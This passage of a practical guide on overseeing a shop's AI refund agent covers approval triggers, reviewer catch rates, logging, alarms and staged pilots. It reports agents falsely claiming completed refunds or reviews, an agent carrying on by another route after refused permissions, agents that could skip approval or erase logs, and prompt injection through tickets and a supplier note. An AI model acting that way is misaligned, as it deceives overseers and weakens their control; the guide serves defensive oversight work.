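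Reviewing all 200 actions a day at four minutes each would take more than 13 hours, so the shop would need almost two full-time reviewers. That would reduce the labor savings the shop bought the agent for, even though approving every action looks safest.

### What sends an action to a person

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending messages. If the shop took that literally, an employee would have to approve every refund and every email. TechInformed reports that the six cyber agencies also want approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. But their examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records, which are much more serious than a $60 refund. The shop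 can reasonably consider irreversibility together with the size of the harm, as it did when it set the $100 limit.

A limit on the refund amount does not catch unusual behaviour. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, asks for fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved commands of that kind. The shop could have an employee review a refund if it is the customer's third in a month, if the order is a year old, or if the ticket includes a claim that a supervisor has already agreed to it.

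People have to set these triggers because an agent that decides when to ask for approval can also decide not to ask. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may find shortcuts that achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. If the refund agent's objective is to close tickets, asking for approval slows it down, and it can avoid the delay by treating a doubtful claim as routine. An attacker could also write a ticket that convinces the agent no approval is necessary. The group should therefore write the triggers, and the payment system should apply them using facts the agent can't change. The agent may request extra reviews but must not be able to cancel any.

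The group also has to decide what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer or says no. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if nobody is available, so a $150 refund requested on Saturday would wait until Monday. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one who refused several permission requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. When a reviewer at the shop refuses a request, the ticket should go to an employee and the agent should lose access to that order.

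### READY

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a way to calculate how much human review an agent needs. The AI company Scale AI published the method, whose name stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, in September. The agent finishes a case, and a rule then either accepts the result or sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = (share accepted without review × success rate of those cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

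The success rate of review is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right result. An agent that is right 80% of the time may be good enough if the rule sends its mistakes to a person and that person corrects them.

Chatrath and colleagues tested confidence-based review on clinical audits. An agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes or no, or reported that data was missing or the case was medically ambiguous, and gave its confidence as a percentage. Cases with confidence below a threshold went to review. The researchers ran 16 agent systems on the same 750 cases, chose each system's threshold using half the cases, and tested it on the other half.

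Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. With no review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. Among the cases not sent for review, Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 78%.

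However, no clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right result in 90% of cases, and they say so clearly. They also repeated the calculation with other assumptions, which changed the comparison considerably:

| Assumed success rate of review | Share GPT-5.4 needs reviewed | Share Sonnet 5 needs reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
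| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review if reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs much more if they are weak. A company choosing between them would have to know how good its reviewers are, which it can't learn from the study. The choice also depends on what counts as success. When the researchers counted serious flaws in how an agent reached its verdict as failures, the required shares rose to 46.9% and 41.6%, and the gap between the systems shrank by almost half.

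The assumed 90% success rate for human reviewers also caps the overall success rate at 90%, because the agents were right on fewer than 90% of the cases they completed alone. Across all systems and targets, lowering the assumed rate to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review from 53.0% to 76.3%. Companies can use the method to find the lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target and compare it with their own staff's rate. At the review shares chosen under the 90% assumption, this minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

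*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, similarly assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI system flags. When reviewers correct 60%, AI-only review brings 17 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 21 when they correct 100%. The simulation sensibly counts the time reviewers spend on failed corrections.

An agent's stated confidence has weaknesses as a trigger for human review. Some Gemini models claimed 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, so no threshold was workable short of reviewing everything. A refund agent also reads text from people who want money, which might make it more confident. The shop can add a review when the agent's confidence is low, but should never cancel one because its confidence is high.

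### The calculation for refunds

Suppose the refund agent completes 70% of requests alone and gets 98% of them right. An employee reviews the other 30%, and 99% of those end correctly:

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.983

The total is 98.3%, above the shop's target of 97%. If review succeeds only 90% of the time, the total falls to 95.6%, below the target, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The target allows six mistakes a day. The agent makes 2.8 in the 140 requests it completes alone, which leaves 3.2 for the 60 that the employee reviews. The employee therefore breaks even by getting 56.8 of the 60 right, or about 94.7%. If the employee gets only 90% right, six of the reviewed requests go wrong and the daily total is 8.8 mistakes.

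Sixty reviews at four minutes each take four hours, half of one employee's working day. The four-minute figure is a guess, and the front-line worker can improve it by timing ten real tickets before the meeting. If a proper review takes eight minutes, the shop needs a full-time reviewer or a shorter list of triggers.

The result also depends on which 30% of requests the employee reviews. Suppose the triggers pick out the difficult requests, and the agent's proposals are right in 85% of them. Without review, the agent would be right in 94.1% of all 200 requests. If the employee reviewed a random 30% instead, the agent would be right in only 94.1% of the cases it completed alone, and even a perfect reviewer could raise overall accuracy only to 95.9%.

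With a $100 limit as the only trigger, a person reviews the refunds that would be expensive to get wrong, but not the smaller ones that the agent is likely to get wrong. A $40 damage claim with a blurry photo is harder to judge than a $150 refund for a parcel that the warehouse has scanned. The shop also needs triggers for these harder cases, and damage claims are an obvious place to start.

If an employee approved everything, accuracy would stay at the agent's 85%, with nine of the 60 proposals wrong. To reach 94.7%, the employee would have to correct about 5.8 of the nine, or 64%, without introducing errors into the others. Most studies of reviewers measure this share, called the catch rate.

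### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Two well-known tendencies make reviewers miss more problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), defines automation bias as trusting an automated system too much because it has worked well before.

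*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone shows little about how carefully users review them. In a test that a research vendor ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

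Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Still, the decline within a session matters for the shop, because one employee with 60 reviews a day would pass the fiftieth every afternoon. The decline may be smaller for refund reviews, which take longer and vary more than coding prompts. Splitting the reviews between two people would be a simple precaution.

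People without a software background did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Approval varied widely by action. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

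Mistakes that produce no warning are particularly hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that produced either correct code, a silent defect that passed the available checks, or a visible failure. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining confident in their judgement. In earlier interviews, one user described becoming "mindless" once the agent was clearly doing a good job. At the shop, a refund to a dishonest customer is a silent defect, since the payment goes through normally and the customer has no reason to complain.

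Even expert reviewers can miss more than half of an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. Reviewers also miss many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises older trials of scientific peer review, including one in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors.

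The table below applies some of these catch rates to the nine wrong proposals the shop's employee would see each day, assuming the employee never overturns a correct one.

| Catch rate | Reviewed requests handled correctly | All requests handled correctly | Mistakes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 85.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 87.0% | 94.7% | 10.6 |
| 44% (*EduPanel*'s experts) | 91.6% | 96.1% | 7.8 |
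| 59.7% (Yan's participants, asked about every action) | 94.0% | 96.8% | 6.4 |
| 64% (break-even) | 94.7% | 97.0% | 6.0 |

At the lowest of these rates, the employee would spend four hours a day to prevent about one mistake.

The table can't reliably predict how well people will review refunds. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most evidence on human oversight is either from artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. A support employee who has handled refunds for years may well review them better than a paid tester reviews a stranger's code. But the studies give the shop no reason to assume a 99% rate, and it can measure its own fairly cheaply.

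### Requests that show the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested better approval requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, an agent is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the rows it came from and to the user's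 original restriction.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Plus exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
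| Same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of the last step, which only rearranged those facts, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved the same number of unsafe requests with each display, 7 of 30.

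In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The shop can therefore be fairly sure that reviewers need the relevant facts, but less sure that a neat summary or clever layout will help them further. If its employee matched the 75.8% catch rate of people using the best display, the shop would handle 97.5% of requests correctly, just above its target.

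IMDA recommends keeping requests short and making the risk clear. For the stained rug, the employee might see this:

> Refund $140 to the card that paid for this order. The customer says the rug arrived stained and sent one photo (open). The shop has refunded this customer for damage twice in the past six weeks. Policy requires the photo to show both the stain and the label.

The employee reviewing a refund should see the amount, card and refund history directly from the shop's systems, because the agent could get them wrong or leave them out. The agent's own explanation is less useful. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, and a tired employee could easily approve a refund because the explanation is persuasive.

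IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a complicated proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and requiring written reasons for high-risk decisions. At the shop, the employee could change a $140 refund to $70 if only half of a set arrived damaged. If the employee had to give a reason for all 60 reviews, they would probably write the same sentence each time, so the shop should ask for one only on the largest refunds.

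### Planted mistakes and audits

The shop can measure its reviewer's catch rate by adding invented requests with known mistakes to the queue. The payment system must identify these requests and pay nothing if the reviewer approves one. Anthropic's vendor took a similar precaution by changing only the text that testers saw, so no dangerous command could run.

The planted mistakes should resemble the failures on the group's list, such as a mistyped order number that would send the money to a stranger. They should also vary in size, because the experts in *EduPanel* caught large errors almost twice as often as small ones. The employees should know that the shop plants mistakes, but not which requests are invented, or they will think the first one they find was meant to trap them.

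One planted request a day gives the shop about 20 in a month. If the employee catches 14 of them, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The shop would need several months to know whether it was above the 64% break-even. It could plant more, but five a day would take the employee an extra 20 minutes. The studies above used planted errors to measure reviewers, so they don't show whether regular planting also keeps people alert.

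IMDA suggests auditing reviewers by how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. A very low override rate or very short response times may mean that they approve everything without looking, but neither figure means much alone. If the agent is wrong in 15% of reviewed cases and the employee overrides it in only 3%, at least four out of five mistakes get through. If the agent is wrong in only 3%, the same override rate could mean that the employee caught every mistake. Speed is ambiguous too, since reviewers were faster with Hossain and colleagues' best display than with the full log.

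A second employee can settle the question by rejudging ten approved refunds a week without seeing the first decision. The same employee could also check a sample of the refunds that the agent issued alone, to see whether its success rate there really is 98%. If the second employee finds many mistakes that the reviewer missed, the shop should look at the workload and the request screen before blaming the reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. A month of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the agent no longer needs review.

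Training seems to help reviewers only a little. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a peer-review trial in which 522 reviewers initially found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training packages brought modest improvements.

### Fewer approvals, better chosen

Claude Code's users reject 3% of its individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. People plausibly give more attention to a rare, substantial decision than to one of many small ones, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

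Reducing the number of requests doesn't automatically improve review. In Yan's experiment, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on everything. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the rules determined which actions participants saw. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Either way, a workshop group can't settle every difficult question by choosing "ask".

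The better way to reduce approvals is to let software handle whatever it can check against a fact. In Anthropic's test, the automated check, which uses a language model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer leaves routine approvals to the automated check but personally reviews work that affects other teams.

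A shop that adds a second language model as a reviewer shouldn't count it as fully independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose shared errors made it worth only about two independent votes. If one model mistakes a shadow in a photo for a stain, another may well do the same. Checking for the warehouse's scan of a returned parcel avoids this weakness.

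Suppose 20 of the 60 daily reviews are refunds over $100 for returned items that the warehouse has already scanned. The payment system could release these without an employee's review if it checked the scan, the price and earlier refunds on the order. The group would have to change the permissions table, but the hourly cap would still limit the total loss. The employee would then have 40 reviews a day, mostly damage claims and unusual cases, and could spend six minutes on each in the same four hours.

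## Telemetry and the time it takes to notice a failure

The shop's employee reviews at most 60 of the 200 daily requests. If the agent makes a mistake on a request the employee doesn't review, the shop will find out only from the customer or from its records. The group therefore has to decide what the agent and its connected systems record and who or what checks those records, and estimate how long a failure could run before anyone noticed.

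### What to record for each action

OpenAI publishes a minimum list of what to collect. Applied to refunds, its main items are these:

| Record | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the task | To tell a customer's ticket from a test or an employee's request |
| Which agent acted, and which version | To see whether a fault began with an update |
| Tool, amount and destination | To find money that went to the wrong person |
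| Approval given, refused or not required | To check that a person agreed to this exact refund |
| Result | To see whether the system accepted or blocked the request |
| Actual change in the affected system | To know whether money left |

Amounts and destinations are easy to leave out of a log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a current draft internet standard's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry that said only "refund issued" would look the same whether the money went to the customer or to a stranger.

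Suppose a customer returns a $40 lampshade from a $120 order, and the payment system is slow to answer the agent. The full record might look like this:

| Time | Event | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Ticket 4127, about order 8810, starts a task for refund agent 1.3 | Ticket system |
| 10:02:19 | The agent requests $40 to the original card for a returned lampshade | Check at the tool boundary |
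| 10:02:19 | The check finds the warehouse scan and passes the request, with no approval required | Check at the tool boundary |
| 10:02:20 | Payment 551 sends $40, and the total refunded on the order rises from $0 to $40 | Payment system |
| 10:02:50 | The agent has received no answer and requests the same refund again | Check at the tool boundary |
| 10:02:51 | The payment system refuses because the item already has a refund, and the total stays at $40 | Payment system |
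| 10:02:58 | The standard confirmation goes to the customer | Email tool |

The second request is a blocked attempt. If the engineer had not limited each returned item to one refund, the request would have been a completed error, and the entry at 10:02:51 would contain a second payment number and a total of $80. The list of the agent's requests would be identical in both cases, so only the payment system's entries show the difference. Blocked attempts are still worth counting because, although one may come from a slow connection, fifty in a day could mean that somebody is probing the limits.

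Every log entry also needs the ticket number that links the action to its approval. In Zhao's worked example, an email's log entry lacks this number and the approval server's log for that hour has been lost, so nobody can establish whether a person approved the email. Zhao would report that question as undecidable and treat the lost log as a separate failing, which is more honest than assuming that the agent did or didn't break the rule.

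If the shop buys its agent, some of these records come from the supplier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, and the companies that deploy agents responsible for configuring it, protecting the logs and setting alerts. According to Clinton, Anthropic's Claude Cowork streams the name, parameters, duration and success or failure of every tool call, along with the user's identity. These records cover the request well, but a successful call doesn't prove that the customer received the money, so the shop still needs the payment system's records.

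### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents often report work that they have not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In one, an airline agent told the customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline conversations and about 47% of failed retail conversations. The retail figure amounts to roughly one in ten of all retail conversations. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

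On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was only 3%. Advani cautions that this was a single setting, which may have differed from the others in more than the customer's ability to check.

The shop's approval rule could make false reports more likely. In an experiment described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A refund over $100 is similar, because the agent can prepare the payment but an employee has to release it. The agent might well tell the customer that the money is on its way while the request is still waiting for approval.

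Agents' reports of what they checked are also unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A refund agent's note that it has compared the photo with the product page is therefore weak evidence that it opened both. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an agent's visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record of what it does.

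The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. Otherwise, a faulty or hijacked agent could remove the evidence of its own actions. Some suppliers instead offer tamper-evident logs, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. This chain of fingerprints reveals later changes to existing entries, but not entries that the agent never wrote. Zhao cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the agent's own software. The chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

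Zhao also proves more generally that an agent's log alone can't reveal whether entries are missing. If the agent issues three refunds and records two, its log is identical to that of an agent that issued only two. The shop therefore needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, and it has to compare the two records in both directions. Looking for a payment behind each recorded refund exposes invented refunds, and looking for a log entry behind each payment exposes missing entries.

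This works only if the agent has its own account. In another part of Zhao's example, the mail server shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

### From records to alarms

Records shorten a failure only if somebody or something checks them. The shop can check them in four ways: alarms based on rules, alarms based on a baseline of normal behaviour, comparisons between agents' reports and system logs, and sampling by people. The agencies recommend the first three, and the fourth comes from the previous section. The examples and times below are illustrative.

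| Check | Refund example | Likely detection time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | More than 20 refunds in ten minutes, when about four is normal | Minutes | Mistakes at an ordinary pace |
| Comparison with normal behaviour | The agent grants 80% of damage claims today, against 55% last month | Hours or days | Faults present since the first day |
| Reconciliation with an independent record | The bank ledger contains a payment that matches no ticket | About a day | Correctly recorded refunds that the shop did not owe |
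| Sampling by people | An employee rejudges 20 of yesterday's refunds | Days or weeks | Rare mistakes, and mistakes that the employee overlooks too |

Fixed limits are the easiest to set up and should cover every attempt at a forbidden action, even a blocked one. Comparing the agent's activity with its normal behaviour requires a few weeks of records first. If the agent has wrongly refused every claim with a dark photo since it started, the baseline will include those refusals, so the comparison won't flag them.

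An attacker's activity can also look normal. In one of the agencies' scenarios, somebody compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done everything, which delays detection. Matching each payment against a purchase order from another system would give the company a better chance of noticing.

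Reconciliation deserves the most effort in the refund workflow, because the shop already has independent records in the bank ledger and the warehouse scans. But a refund for a fraudulent damage claim will match all of these records, and only a person who looks at the photo again is likely to catch it. If a new fault affects 5% of the agent's refunds and an employee rechecks a random sample of 20 a day, each day's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one bad refund. If the fault affects 1%, the chance is 18%, and the employee would take five or six days on average to find a bad refund, assuming they recognise the first one they see.

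### Daily reconciliation against a five-minute alarm

A check that runs at regular intervals and can recognise a fault will detect it within one interval, plus any delay in the records. With no delay, a daily check finds the fault within 24 hours, and a check every five minutes finds it within five minutes. If the fault starts at a random time, the next check comes half an interval later on average.

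Suppose the shop's connection to its payment provider breaks at 9:15 on Tuesday morning. The shop's system keeps marking refunds as sent, but the provider receives none. At 25 requests an hour, the agent handles about 194 more by the end of the day at 17:00. If all were valid, about 194 customers would have been sent a confirmation email without receiving their refund. A daily reconciliation at 9:00 would find the gap on Wednesday, 23 hours and 45 minutes after the connection broke.

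An alarm that compares refunds sent with refunds accepted by the provider every five minutes would detect the fault after two or three requests.

The five-minute alarm has to use the provider's confirmations because the bank ledger updates only once a day. The alarm can catch likely faults quickly, but the shop should also keep the daily reconciliation against the bank ledger, since the provider's confirmations could be wrong.

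The group includes both detection time and response time in its blast-radius estimate. An alarm might detect a failure within minutes and send an email at eight on Friday evening, but nobody may read the email until Monday. For each alarm, the group should write down who receives it and during which hours. When nobody is on duty, the alarm has to pause refunds itself, at thresholds the group sets along with the stop criteria.

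Clinton expected records from Anthropic's incident-response agent to reveal anything unexpected in "minutes, not weeks", because every action went straight to the security team's monitoring system. He contrasts this with the average of 67 days that companies take to contain an incident caused by an insider. Containing an incident takes longer than noticing it, and he publishes no measured detection times, so the comparison is better evidence of his goal than of the agent's results. The shop can measure its own detection time before the pilot by having the engineer break the provider connection in the test system without warning and time how long the alarm takes to reach the right person.

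### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive alarm finds more failures but also interrupts people more often for nothing. Advani's study gives unusually clear figures. A simple statistical program learned which patterns of words tended to accompany false claims of success, then flagged the most suspicious conversations:

| Conversations flagged | False claims found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
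| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best language model given the same job found only 13% of the false claims when it flagged 10% of the conversations. The models tended to take confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

These figures imply that about 7% of the conversations contained a false claim, which would be 14 of the shop's 200 daily requests. If the program flagged 10%, the employee would have 20 conversations to check, and ten of them would contain a false claim. If the shop's agent made only two false claims a day and the program were just as accurate, the program would find one or two of them and raise about 11 false alarms, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct. As the agent improves, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and an employee who has just dismissed several in a row may not look closely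 at the next one.

The shop can already avoid most of this problem for refunds by having the email tool hold each confirmation until the payment system reports a completed refund. Advani recommends direct checks like this when the stakes are high, and notes that the statistical program needs 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind in a new setting, which a shop doesn't have on its first day.

For alarms that do require judgement, the group can start from the time available. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate and the employee has an hour a day, the employee can handle six. The shop should set the thresholds so that an ordinary day produces fewer than six, and keep separate, stricter alarms for leaked data and forbidden actions.

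### Actions that are risky only because of earlier steps

Alarms that check one action at a time miss some failures, such as a refund on an order that an employee has already replaced.

Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, built a test around this problem. They wrote 100 workflows in which an agent's final action would break company policy because of something earlier, and paired each one with a safe workflow that ended in the same action. The hidden problem was one of four kinds, with 25 workflows each:

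- harmless pieces of information became sensitive in combination;
- the recipient was wrong;
- a required approval was missing;
- the agent had drifted from its assigned task.

In one workflow, an agent publishes a spring-sale update to a product page. The update has a reviewer's approval in the safe version but still needs it in the risky one.

A language model given only the final action and the policies detected 9 of the 100 violations. When it was also given the earlier steps and related records, and had to work out the current state of approvals, recipients and data, it detected 96 and wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe workflows. Four other models showed a similar gap in detection between the two conditions.

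The researchers then tested existing types of safeguards. The first column of figures also includes workflows with more obvious risks, and the second covers only the 100 described above.

| Safeguard | Violation rate by outcome | History-dependent violations it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 42% | 100% |
| Rules for each step | 10% | 100% |
| Language model judging the current action | 7% | 67% |
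| Rules applied to the earlier steps | 12% | 92% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole sequence | 3% | 39% |

Rules for each step stopped none of the history-dependent violations, though a company that looked only at the first column might be satisfied with those rules. Rules applied to the earlier steps still missed 92% of them. The software has to work out what the earlier steps mean for the action it is about to allow.

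Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a real online retailer's marketing agent. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and violations appeared in 8% of outcomes. But residual risk, their measure of proposed actions that would break policy given the earlier steps, was 61%. For example, a campaign draft might contain internal cost prices but not yet have been sent to the outside marketing platform, so no harm had occurred. The researchers replayed each flagged action in a closed environment and counted it only if it broke a policy there.

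The paper defines the 61% as a share of risky workflows, so it does not mean that 61% of all campaigns were unsafe. Cong and colleagues don't report how many workflows they audited. They designed the 100 test cases to look harmless at the last step, so the gap between 9 and 96 doesn't show how common such cases are in ordinary work. A language model made the main judgements, although it agreed well with two human annotators. The study still gives good reason not to treat a low violation total as proof of safety.

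The shop should therefore link records by order as well as by ticket, and include what employees do. Fixed rules can then check for replacements, earlier refunds and disputes with the card company before each refund. Less predictable cases could go to a language-model check like the researchers', which took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 per action. Checking 400 refunds and emails a day would cost the shop about $1.12. If the check wrongly flagged 2.5% of them, as it did with safe actions in the retailer's audit, an employee would also have to deal with ten false alarms a day.

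### The privacy cost of keeping records

Checking an order's history requires the shop to keep more data, and a complete log can become a second customer database. Refund tickets contain addresses, photos of people's homes, and sometimes explanations that customers would not want many employees to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a log containing full tasks, reasoning and retrieved personal data is a high-value target for attackers.

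OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions but as little of the content itself as possible. The refund log can contain the order number, amount, policy version and decision, with a link to the ticket instead of a copy. An investigator who suspects hidden instructions can still open the original ticket, but somebody who steals the log gets much less. If the shop has to delete a customer's data, it can remove the ticket's text without searching through months of prompts.

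Smaller records are also easier to use. The agencies note that agents' long reasoning and repeated context produce very large logs, which makes meaningful information hard to find.

Someone has to check the supplier's default settings before the first real ticket. Clinton says Claude Cowork's stream includes prompt content by default, while Claude Code's leaves it out. He advises settling any privacy objections before turning the stream on. At the shop, the legal or privacy specialist should decide who may read the records and how long to keep them. The shop might keep full prompts for 30 days to help with investigations, and payment records for as long as accounting law requires. Thirty days is only an example, but the period has to be longer than the slowest check so that the evidence still exists when someone notices a failure.

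## Staged pilots and success criteria

Once the records and alarms work, the shop can test how the agent handles real requests. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can anticipate every risk. The five stages below are a synthesis, and the quantities suit a shop with 200 requests a day.

| Stage | At the shop | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
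| Replay of past cases | 300 old tickets in a test system | At least as many correct decisions as staff made, and no completed forbidden action |
| Running beside staff without effect | Two weeks of today's tickets, with refunds going to a test system | Results close to the replay, complete records, and alarms that reach the right person |
| Drafting for approval | 60 randomly chosen requests a day for three weeks | The full success criterion, met on these 900 requests |
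| Acting alone within caps | 20 refunds a day of up to $25 each, for eight weeks | No serious failure, and no rise in complaints or card disputes |
| Wider use | Higher limits and new kinds of request, one at a time | Separate evidence for each extension |

### What each stage can teach

A replay takes little effort, so the engineer can repeat it after every change to the agent. The engineer can also test different review rules on the same saved runs. For example, the shop could quickly see how many mistakes would have gone to an employee if the approval limit were $50 instead of $100. Chatrath and colleagues explain that this method works when a person reviews only finished work, because the review then can't alter what the agent did. A replay can't show how a customer would answer the agent's question, or what the agent would do after an employee rejected its refund.

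When the agent is tested on past tickets, the engineer has to restore each order to its state when the ticket arrived. Otherwise the order may already show the refund that staff issued, and the agent may simply copy it. Staff decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the agent. If staff were right on 94% of tickets, a perfect agent would disagree with them on the other 6%, so someone who knows the policy well has to settle the disagreements.

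Next, the agent works through today's tickets while staff handle them as usual. It now has to deal with photos that fail to load and a slow payment provider, and the shop finds out whether its telemetry records everything. Staff shouldn't see the agent's decisions at this stage, because they might start to follow them and the shop would lose its independent comparison. The agent's emails aren't sent, so the shop still learns nothing about how customers respond.

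In the drafting stage, the agent's work reaches customers for the first time, but only after an employee approves it. The shop can now measure how long a review takes, how many mistakes the reviewer catches and which drafts need rewriting. The main danger is counting every approved draft as correct, because reviewers often approve mistakes. A second employee should therefore decide each request from the ticket alone.

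When the agent first acts alone, it should get the easiest work, such as refunds for returned items that the warehouse has scanned. Refusals still go to an employee. With a limit of 20 refunds a day and $25 per refund, the agent can pay out at most $500 a day, and an employee can recheck every refund the next morning. This stage needs eight weeks because a customer may take weeks to notice a missing refund or dispute a charge with the card company.

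A careful rollout can quickly become careless as use widens, because by then everyone is used to the agent. Evidence from scanned returns doesn't show whether the agent can handle damage claims, which depend on photos and the customer's word. Damage claims should go back to the drafting stage even if the agent has issued a thousand other refunds without trouble.

### Writing the success criterion

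The group has to write down a baseline, a definition of a correct case, a target, a way of choosing the sample and a cost limit before it sees any results. A criterion like "the pilot went well" is too vague, because people who want the agent will read almost any result that way.

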